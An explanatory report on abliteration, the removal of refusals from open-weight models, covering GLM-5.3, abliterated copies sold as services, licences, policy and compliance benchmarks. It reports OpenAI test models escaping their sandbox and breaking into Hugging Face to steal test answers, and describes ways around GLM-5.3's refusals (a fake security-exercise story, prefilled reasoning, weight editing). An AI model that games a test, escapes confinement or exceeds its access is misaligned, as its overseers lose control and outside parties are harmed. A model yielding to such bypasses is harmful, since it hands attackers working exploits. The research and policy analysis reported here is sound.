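Hadetskyi and colleagues at the security company Cracken AI tried to remove refusals about hacking while keeping other refusals. Some models, such as Mistral Large, seemed resistant in their tests, but they acknowledged that other tools can uncensor these models by removing refusals on every subject. A model that resists selective removal is therefore not necessarily hard to uncensor.

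There is also some evidence that resistance is partly a side effect of a model's architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale the outputs of their internal components, which lets part of the refusal signal survive the edit. When Young adjusted one direction-based method to allow for this, refusals fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma 4 but only 4.2 on Gemma 2. The adjusted edit also reduced Gemma 4's average ability by about 21 points. In the OLMo pair, the newer model kept 61 points more refusals than the older one before the adjustment and 57 points more after it, so rescaling accounts for only a small part of Olmo 3.1's resistance to that method.

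Training is a plausible cause of the rest. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared versions of one small model pretrained with different safety data. Versions trained on several kinds of safety data kept most of their refusals after abliteration, while versions that had learned a narrow style of refusing were vulnerable. A developer trying only to improve a model's ordinary behaviour could make it more resistant in this way. Young suggested that Olmo 3.1 may have learned more varied ways to begin a refusal, but did not test the idea. Such variety weakened abliteration in an experiment on a much smaller OLMo model.

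Hadetskyi and colleagues concluded that the type of safety training was the best predictor of how a model responds to abliteration. Their evidence is fairly weak. In their sample, almost every type of training was used by only one developer, so its effect cannot be separated from everything else that developer did. Models with the same type of training also responded very differently. Refusals fell by 38.9 points on Qwen3 8B and by only 1.4 on Qwen3 14B.

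These experiments can identify a limit of the method and sometimes trace resistance to the architecture. They cannot show whether a developer intended the resistance, because training could produce the same results by design or by accident. OLMo is the best candidate for further investigation because the Allen Institute publishes its training data, so researchers could look for examples written to make refusals harder to remove. For most other models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

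The explanations can also overlap. Something about Olmo 3.1 probably makes direction-based editing less effective, whether or not the Allen Institute intended it, but ARA's success shows that the model resists only some methods.

### Whether the developers claim tamper resistance

Google does not claim that Gemma 4 resists refusal removal better than earlier Gemma models. The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports "major improvements" in content safety over those models, with few violations of Google's policies and few unjustified refusals. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, which describes the model's abilities, limits and intended uses, repeats these results.

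Google ran its safety tests of Gemma 4 "without safety filters", which seems to mean that it switched off any separate filters around the model but left the model's trained tendency to refuse in place. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss with its refusals removed, but the safety section of Google's report describes no such test of Gemma 4. Google DeepMind filtered unsafe material out of the training data, but it does not present this as protection against tampering. It encourages developers who build on Gemma to add their own safeguards.

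Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B has no safety section. It covers the model's architecture, its results in areas such as coding and office work, and instructions for running it. It doesn't mention refusals, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3.8 refuses more harmful prompts than Qwen2.5 did.

The Allen Institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes safety tests that use harmful requests and jailbreaks. On one jailbreak test, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score rose from 20.2 in version 3.0 to 54.7 in version 3.1. This shows better resistance to hostile prompts, but the tests do not change the model's weights. Young tested a different variant of Olmo 3.1, which does not reason at length before it answers. No claim of tamper resistance is known for Olmo 3.1 or Mistral Small 3.2, although the absence of such a claim is less certain for these models than for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.

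A developer could keep a defence secret to make it harder for attackers to adapt. This seems unlikely for Gemma 4, because Google publicised its other safety improvements and would have had good reason to mention this one. Any extra resistance Gemma 4 has is more likely to be an accidental side effect. A secret defence is harder to rule out for Olmo 3.1, because its resistance to direction-based editing is much larger.

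### What model cards usually cover

A developer's silence about tampering is weak evidence of its intentions, because many model cards contain little about safety of any kind. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Almost all had a model card, but only 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers called safety-specific fields, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

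The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer, and a model's popularity made practically no difference. Meta and Google used many safety-related terms in their model cards, while Qwen used few. Chae and colleagues also found that many cards contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail.

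Even the 75.2% figure probably overstates how many cards discuss safety usefully. The researchers searched the cards for keywords based on a US government list of AI risks, and some keywords are very broad. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and any word beginning with "environment" counts towards environmental harm. Qwen3.8 came out too late for the study, but its card advertises "core capabilities" and better handling of "environment feedback", so the card would have matched several risk categories without discussing any risks.

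The keyword list also has no terms for refusals, jailbreaks, fine-tuning or tampering, so the study cannot show how many developers claim that their safeguards survive changes to the weights, or how many warn that they do not. Searching for such terms would help, but someone would still have to read the results, because "resists tampering" and "we did not test resistance to tampering" both contain "tampering".

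Chae and colleagues proposed a standard safety card that would address part of this gap. The card has a box to tick if people can remove the model's guardrails by editing its parameters, and space for the most effective method and the effort it took. These details would matter more than the tick, because a developer who had tried only the method that failed on Gemma 4 could have left the box empty in good faith.

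## GLM-5.3 and its abliterated versions

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can write working cyberattacks. Z.ai delayed the weights for safety work, but abliterated versions appeared within days after it published them, and a Californian startup began selling access to one. US government testers called GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking so far. Anthropic found that simple tricks often got past the original model's refusals, which suggests that abliteration mostly makes misuse more convenient. Z.ai's licence allows altered copies, and other Chinese developers' new terms mainly cover who may sell access to their models. A voluntary US testing scheme excludes open models.

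### A release with a delay

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

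Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to training after pretraining, since the two share a base model. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", although Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. On ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks in turning software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 within a two-hour limit, and GLM-5.2 solved 29. Filtering the pretraining data is one of the more durable safeguards against biological misuse, but it may do less against hacking because a developer can add so much of the skill later.

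Z.ai had described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the download. OpenAI tested a version of gpt-oss without refusals, but Z.ai's model card reports no such test.

Z.ai released the weights for GLM-5.3 on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze. The model has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre hardware. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, with 321 billion parameters. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the larger model about 94,000 times.

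### What the licence allows

The GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word. It lets people modify the model, create derivatives and sell them. It does not prohibit removing refusals, so an abliterated GLM-5.3 does not breach it.

Z.ai added one condition to GLM-5.3's licence, and *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the condition in full. It applies to companies that let others run or fine-tune models as a service and that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. These companies must pass a Z.ai security review before they use GLM-5.3 or a derivative commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Earlier GLM models, including GLM-5.2, came under the plain MIT licence.

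This condition could let Z.ai stop a very large cloud company from hosting an abliterated copy. But it exempts smaller hosts, which may have less money to spend on preventing misuse. A host's revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous its service is. Z.ai may have wanted bargaining power over its biggest potential competitors more than control over safety. The condition does not apply to Flash, which has a plain MIT licence.

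### How soon the refusals came off

An abliterated GLM-5.3 was online by 29 August, four days after the original weights were released, according to the date on dealignai's *GLM 5.3 CRACK Abliterated NVFP4* (2026). This version was advertised for offensive cybersecurity, and it stayed on Hugging Face when the site took down a similar one in October.

On 31 August a startup called Abliteration AI launched its own version of GLM-5.3, as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). The company, founded in 2025 and based in Palo Alto, promises AI that "doesn't say no". It told customers that it had removed the refusals by orthogonalisation, another name for the standard abliteration edit. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) noted that outsiders cannot verify that the company made the edit itself,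 because other abliterated versions were already public.

Abliteration AI runs the model on computers it controls and charges customers to send it requests, but does not offer the weights. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises to security testers, machine learning researchers and defence contractors, among others. The company reports strong early demand for testing AI agents like those banks use, for example to see whether someone could trick an agent into an unauthorised action. A model that often refuses to write such tricks is of little use for this testing.

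The service blocks requests about self-harm and sexual content involving children, and business customers can add their own rules and keep logs. But it does not routinely verify customers' identities, because the company thinks such checks are a poor way to separate legitimate users from abusive ones. For regular access, it stores only operational data, not prompts or replies. This protects security firms' confidential work but could leave investigators with little evidence after a crime.

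Paid access matters more for GLM-5.3 than for the smaller models that people abliterate on laptops. Few people own the hardware to run its 753 billion parameters, so many would have to rent computers or pay a host. Regulators could target the hosts, but closing one might not reduce access much, because AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers abliterated GLM-5.3 from several providers and switches automatically if one fails. It does the same for an abliterated DeepSeek model.

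### How dangerous the testers found the model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. Anthropic published a study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed figures from both. The security company Irregular reported its own tests in late October, and AsiaOne covered them in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

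| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% for the best US score |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% for the best US score |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% for Claude Mythos Preview; 0% for GLM-5.2 |
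| Irregular | Simulated attacks with several stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Irregular's best result for an open model |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an exploit, a working attack, from a known flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI and Anthropic got very different scores because CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts at each task, while Anthropic counted how many attempts produced a complete exploit. Both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off.

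CAISI's and Anthropic's conclusions are also closer than they sound. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly as good as its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had made available only to selected defenders. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the comparison fits CAISI's estimate quite well. The small gaps between the two models in Anthropic's tests could also be due to chance.

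Anthropic's staff also tested the models on more realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Flash is downloaded more than the larger model and has a looser licence, so that session may be a better guide to the likely spread of these abilities than the larger model's scores.

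Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Its claims about GLM-5.3's abilities still look sound, because CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the model unusually strong. The Japanese institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

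Nathan Lambert pointed out in an essay that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (covered in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But six weeks is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used.

### How much abliteration adds

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone plainly asks it to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around this in a simulated environment, with 50 runs of each. In the first, they told the model that it was taking part in a security exercise, and it complied in 64% of runs. In the second, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning themselves, as if it had already decided to help, and it complied in 92%. In the third, they used an abliterated version of the model, which complied in all 50 runs.

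These results suggest that abliteration adds little for a skilled attacker. If each run is independent, an attacker who tries the cover story three times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning worked almost as well as abliteration, and the difference could be chance, since each method had only 50 runs. Anyone who has the weights can do this without editing them.

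Abliteration makes a much bigger difference to someone who makes a harmful request directly. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while Anthropic's abliterated version refused only 2 to 12%, with no loss on science questions. The "100%" result therefore applies only to the simulated attacks. A beginner who would not think of a cover story, or who gives up after one refusal, gains the most. Such a person is also unlikely to have a data centre, so paid services and abliterated copies of smaller models are especially relevant to them.

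Cost is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic's abliteration took about 2,200 GPU hours, or $4,400, and it estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. Both figures are far higher than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, but once one person has abliterated a model and shared it, everyone else can use that copy.

Anthropic concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", which is somewhat too strong. The model refused most openly harmful requests, and a safeguard that stops only careless or unskilled people can still prevent some harm. But the refusals offered no meaningful protection against someone willing to spend a few minutes on a cover story.

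In Anthropic's comparison with its own models, Fasano and colleagues reported that these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. But they could try only the cover story, because Anthropic does not let customers write the start of Claude's reasoning or edit its weights. The comparison is therefore good evidence that keeping a model closed prevents abliteration, but weaker evidence that Claude's training to refuse is harder to remove.

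The cover story result is also ambiguous, since real security testers run such exercises and want a model that will help. In July, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during an attack after a commercial model had refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A model cannot easily verify a person's claim to be a defender. The safeguard figures also depend more on Anthropic's own claims than the other figures do, because the published results from CAISI and Irregular mainly concern ability.

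### What Z.ai and other Chinese developers have done

It is unclear whether Z.ai has replied to Anthropic or CAISI, or changed its plans for later models. Its known precautions, the two-week delay and the security review, came before the assessments. The GLM-5.3 model card does not mention abliterated copies, and the licence permits them. Z.ai seems to have used the delay to prepare defenders and improve the original model. It has not tried to control what people do with the weights after release.

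Brand and Lambert noted that the strongest Chinese developers were adopting more restrictive licences in 2026, while Google and Meta were moving to Apache 2.0. The new restrictions mostly concern companies that make money from a model:

| Developer | Terms | What they mean for an abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3: security review for the largest hosts. Flash: MIT | Allowed, but the largest hosts need approval for GLM-5.3 |
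| Moonshot | Kimi K3: commercial agreement for companies that sell access or fine-tuning | Moonshot could refuse to let a company sell access |
| Alibaba | Largest Qwen3.8 model: custom licence. Several smaller Qwen models: Apache 2.0 | Allowed under Apache 2.0; unclear under the custom licence |
| DeepSeek | R1: MIT | Allowed |
| MiniMax | M3: commercial agreement above a revenue threshold, and a list of forbidden uses | May depend on what the copy is for |

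Unlike Meta's Llama licence, none of the terms that Brand and Lambert describe specifically forbids removing refusals. Moonshot's terms could still be the most useful against a company like Abliteration AI, which would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to an abliterated Kimi K3. Moonshot could refuse without proving that anyone had removed a safeguard. It would have no such power over someone who ran a copy privately.

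Public statements from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot about abliterated copies are harder to find than their licences. Their silence might mean that they accept these copies as a consequence of open release, or only that they see no benefit in drawing attention to them. DeepSeek's choice of the MIT licence for R1 is slightly better evidence of acceptance, because the licence left DeepSeek no contractual means of objecting.

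### Rules for open-weight developers

In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for leading AI developers to submit new models for safety checks before release. The framework does not cover open-source models, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found it shocking that a US company could sell dangerous capabilities with no oversight. He was responding to Abliteration AI, a startup that only edits and hosts someone else's model, so a rule for developers such as Z.ai would not necessarily cover it.

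On 29 September, the day Anthropic published its study, President Trump and technology executives signed a document in which AI companies agreed to "self-police". Trump reportedly called it "morally binding" (Wright, *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, 2026). A promise by American companies does not restrain a Chinese developer or the people who alter its models.

CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models but publishes its results after release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after the model and described the model's safeguards and security as "mixed". The assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 23 days after the weights were released, when abliterated copies had been available for almost three weeks. Anthropic has asked governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Such tests could warn defenders but could influence the release only if Z.ai shared the model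 beforehand.

In early August, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the US as also weighing a stronger measure, a ban on open-weight AI. The dispute continued into mid-October, when *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) contrasted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who urged caution, with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who wanted more American open models. Each man's company stands to profit from the policy he prefers.

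A ban might stop American hosts from selling access to GLM-5.3, but it could not delete the copies people already have. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in July that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about securing their computer systems. That advice is convincing for models already in circulation but less so for future ones, since even a few months' delay could give defenders time to fix flaws.

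The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers that offer them in the EU. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of models that powerful must assess and reduce serious risks, which could reasonably include the risk that someone removes a model's refusals. It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 falls into this category.

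The Act is less likely to apply to someone who abliterates a model, because abliteration uses only a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of that computing.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They cover a chatbot that Z.ai runs for Chinese users but do not clearly cover weights that people download and alter abroad.

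## The argument over whether models without refusals should stay available

Supporters of abliterated models argue that security workers need AI that doesn't refuse, and that a few companies should not decide what it may discuss. Opponents argue that these models help terrorists and criminals. Altered models answer far more harmful requests than ordinary ones, but there is much less evidence about how useful the answers are. It is unclear whether an abliterated model has contributed to an actual attack. Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the company investigated it with an open-weight model that had not been abliterated.

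### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI system acting on its own broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the system got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. It then stole credentials and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

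The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse it. The staff first tried commercial models, sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, the company said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials had to leave the company.

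Hugging Face advised other organisations to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that attackers ignore guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. He said open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security".

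At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, which were not open-weight, had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had made both less likely to refuse in order to measure their full ability. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

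### What the attack does and does not show

Hugging Face's disclosure names the original GLM-5.2 from Z.ai's account and does not mention an abliterated version. The episode is good evidence that safeguards on commercial services can obstruct defenders and that a model they can run themselves is a valuable backup. It does not show that defenders need a model without refusals, because the original was enough.

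This may be because a commercial provider can screen requests with separate filters, which are absent when a company runs an open-weight model itself. GLM-5.2 may also have refused less than its American competitors, since US government testers described its safeguards as "mixed". Other security work could be harder with an ordinary model, which might refuse to write a working exploit for a team testing a fix even though it helps a team read logs.

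In The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the episode "a clear example of why open models actually make cyber defense easier". His conclusion about open-weight models is reasonable, but it supports the case for abliterated ones only indirectly.

Opponents can reply that closed developers could check who their customers are and relax the safeguards for genuine defenders. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, but only after the attack, by adding it to a trusted access programme. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objected that only a few hundred organisations have access to the most capable American models for cybersecurity, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. Trusted access also requires a company to send its data to someone else. But many small companies lack the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so approved access might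 help them more than an open-weight model.

Opponents of abliteration can also point out that the attack came from models that OpenAI had made less likely to refuse. Axios reported that experts had warned that open models, whose guardrails are easy to remove, would be able to carry out similar attacks within months. GLM-5.3, released the following month, brought open models closer to that capability.

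However, nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. They did so to cheat on a test, and it is unclear whether their usual refusals would have stopped them. The incident is better evidence of what capable models can do than of what malicious people do with models that never refuse.

### Security work and the power to set limits

Models without refusals have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR, in a report on WYSU, that they can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the counterterrorism centre NCITE, said police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. A model that refuses to describe attacks would be of little use for this kind of defence planning.

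These users do not necessarily need public downloads. OpenAI reduced its models' refusals for a legitimate test without releasing the altered models, and a police force could abliterate its own copy of an open-weight model. But if the police can easily make this edit, so can many criminals. In that case, removing public copies would inconvenience both groups, and the effect on safety would depend on which group gives up sooner.

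Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is more concerned about power than about security work. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may discuss, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". The July attack gives that worry some support, because OpenAI was using less restricted versions of its models than its ordinary customers had.

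Weidmann's first point is strongest where developers and governments disagree about what is harmful. Sokhansanj, who tested uncensored models in 2025, based more than a quarter of the test prompts on Chinese regulations. Some were requests for help with acts that are harmful anywhere, such as screening out Uyghur job applicants. Others were requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, or for ways to organise an unsanctioned strike in Shenzhen. These are ordinary political activities in many countries, and a user there has good reason to object if a model refuses.

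But abliteration usually removes refusals on every subject, not only the disputed ones. Someone who wants to discuss Taiwan could use a model from another country instead of an abliterated one that will also help plan a bombing. Sokhansanj suggested letting communities or individuals adjust a model to their own values, so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored one. This could resolve many disputes about politics, but perhaps not Weidmann's objection, since a developer would still have to decide how much users could adjust.

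Weidmann also compares AI to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". The comparison seems limited, because a search engine can lead a person to dangerous instructions but does not congratulate them on their plan or help them revise it. Hunter observed some abliterated models responding to plans for violence with cheerful praise, and worried about how this might affect someone with no other social contact.

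### Evidence of interest from extremists and criminals

Extremists and criminals have shown some interest in these models. WYSU reported that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, had found a message in a pro-ISIS chat room from someone who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

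Such messages are weak evidence of harm. People boast online, and neither example shows that the person received useful help or acted on it. The messages do show that some people with bad intentions know about these models. 10a Labs' finding that a quarter of the applications built on uncensored models were malicious supports this, although the company defined "malicious" broadly.

NCITE held a closed-door demonstration on 22 April 2026 to show members of the US House of Representatives what the models could produce. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account of the event. Members could question several American and foreign models, whose names the organisers concealed. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, including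 suggestions on where to find the target.

NCITE also said researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Representative Gabe Evans said the models at the demonstration had also answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

The demonstration clearly showed the lack of refusals, but the published account includes no assessment of whether the answers were correct. An answer about a nuclear bomb may be wrong, and even a correct one does not supply the nuclear material. A kidnapping plan needs much less specialist knowledge, so a mediocre answer might be more useful there, but it might also add little to what the person could work out alone.

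### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj measured compliance more systematically by giving 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five originals. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj revised them by hand, avoiding well-known safety tests in case people had used those to train the uncensored models. The prompts covered subjects such as drug synthesis, phishing, disinformation and discrimination.

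GPT-5 graded the responses. Sokhansanj also graded 300 of them by hand, and 99.7% of those grades matched GPT-5's on whether the model had complied. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the originals with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters matched the compliance rates of much larger ones.

These averages do not isolate the effect of abliteration. Some of the modified models had also been fine-tuned or merged, and the test included the original versions of only a few. The originals also varied, and one unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the prompts. Alice's test, reported by Orr, was a cleaner comparison because it ran the same six models before and after modification with Heretic.

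A third set of results concerns terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a benchmark that the British non-profit had built and funded itself. The benchmark covered 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the open-weight models were altered versions that other people had published. The prompts covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, such as making explosives and acquiring firearms. Each was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model.

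Some of the testers' prompts stated a wish to cause harm, others gave no reason, and others claimed to come from a researcher. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same.

| Test | Models | Ordinary models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 5 ordinary, 20 altered | Complied with 19.2% | Complied with 80.0% |
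| Orr | 6, before and after Heretic | Consistently refused | Complied with 96–100% |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 25 ordinary, 2 altered | Did not fully refuse about 39% (estimate) | Complied with 89% and 100% |

The 39% is an estimate because Tech Against Terrorism gave a full refusal rate of 57% for all 27 models combined. If each model answered the same number of prompts, the 25 models other than the two altered ones failed to refuse fully about 39% of the time. That figure includes responses that began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

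All three tests support the claim that removing safeguards greatly increases compliance. They differ on how much protection the unaltered models had. The original models in Alice's test almost always refused its openly dangerous requests, while many of the ordinary models in the terrorism benchmark were already fairly willing to help. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest in that benchmark. The two altered models and two from Mistral ranked lowest.

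### Whether the answers are useful

A model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. Sokhansanj's test would count a methamphetamine recipe as compliance whether or not it worked, and Alice's test had the same limitation. A small model that never refuses may confidently give wrong answers.

The terrorism benchmark also estimated "uplift", or how much a response adds to what someone could otherwise find. For each prompt, the testers ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much more the response provided. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they also considered whether the answer was accurate. Tech Against Terrorism reported that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what was easy to find by searching.

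This is better evidence of danger than a compliance rate, but it does not measure what people can do with the answers, because no volunteers tried to complete a task with and without a model. A person may misunderstand correct instructions, lack the materials or lose their nerve. Asking only single questions could also make the models look less dangerous than they are, because a real user can ask for corrections and more detail.

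The announcement also gives no separate uplift figure for the two altered models. This matters because nine of the 27 models produced accurate, detailed instructions for a dangerous weapon at least once. Only two of the 27 had lost their safeguards, so at least seven of the nine still had them.

Supporters of abliterated models can argue that banning them would leave many other sources of dangerous help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Character.AI sometimes encouraged violence, so abliterated models are not the only ones that cheerfully approve of a user's plans.

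The best reply is that companies can correct a chatbot they run. After the tests, Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. A company can also suspend an account or give investigators its records. Nobody can take these steps with an abliterated model on a private computer, and users can turn to such a model when a chatbot refuses. Because ordinary chatbots also fail, abliterated models add less danger than they otherwise would, but they still add some.

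### Harm that has already occurred

Terrorists, other extremists and people involved in mass violence have used AI as an "operational assistant" in over 30 known cases, according to Tech Against Terrorism. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The danger is real, but AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since some attackers might have done the same thing without it.

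The total also does not show how many attackers used an abliterated model. The man suspected of a deadly shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, an ordinary chatbot, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

Abliterated models may have caused harm that has gone unreported. Companies that run commercial chatbots keep records that police can request, while a model on someone's laptop may leave no trace outside it, so cases involving local models are less likely to become public. But the same lack of records means that opponents cannot show how common such cases are, and a high compliance rate does not show this either.

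More capable models could change the balance even if there has been little harm so far. Stokel-Walker reported that George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open-weight models had become almost as good as the best closed ones and were available "to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz has a commercial interest in this warning because CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, and "almost as good" overstates how well open-weight models do on some tasks. Still, an abliterated model that can find unknown browser flaws is a more serious concern than one that writes a clumsy phishing email.

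### Possible compromises

Andrew Arditi, who led the research behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker in November 2026, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He and his colleagues saw little added risk in the method in their 2024 paper, but models have since become much more capable and abliteration much easier.

Tech Against Terrorism objects to abliterated copies but does not want a ban on open models. It proposes working through the companies that distribute models and testing models before release, and it wants governments to track the circulation of abliterated copies. Thinking Machines favours choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" for each new model while helping defenders prepare. This approach would not address models already in circulation.

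A hub could also keep original models freely available but require people to explain why they need an abliterated one. Hugging Face could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 under such a rule, so its experience in July is not an argument against the rule. Security testers and researchers could apply for abliterated models, but they would lose some privacy and time, and an independent researcher might struggle to prove a legitimate purpose.

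Weidmann would probably object that the hub had become another small group deciding who may use AI. The rule would help mainly by slowing down people who want dangerous help but cannot or will not remove a model's refusals themselves, and Heretic has reduced their number.
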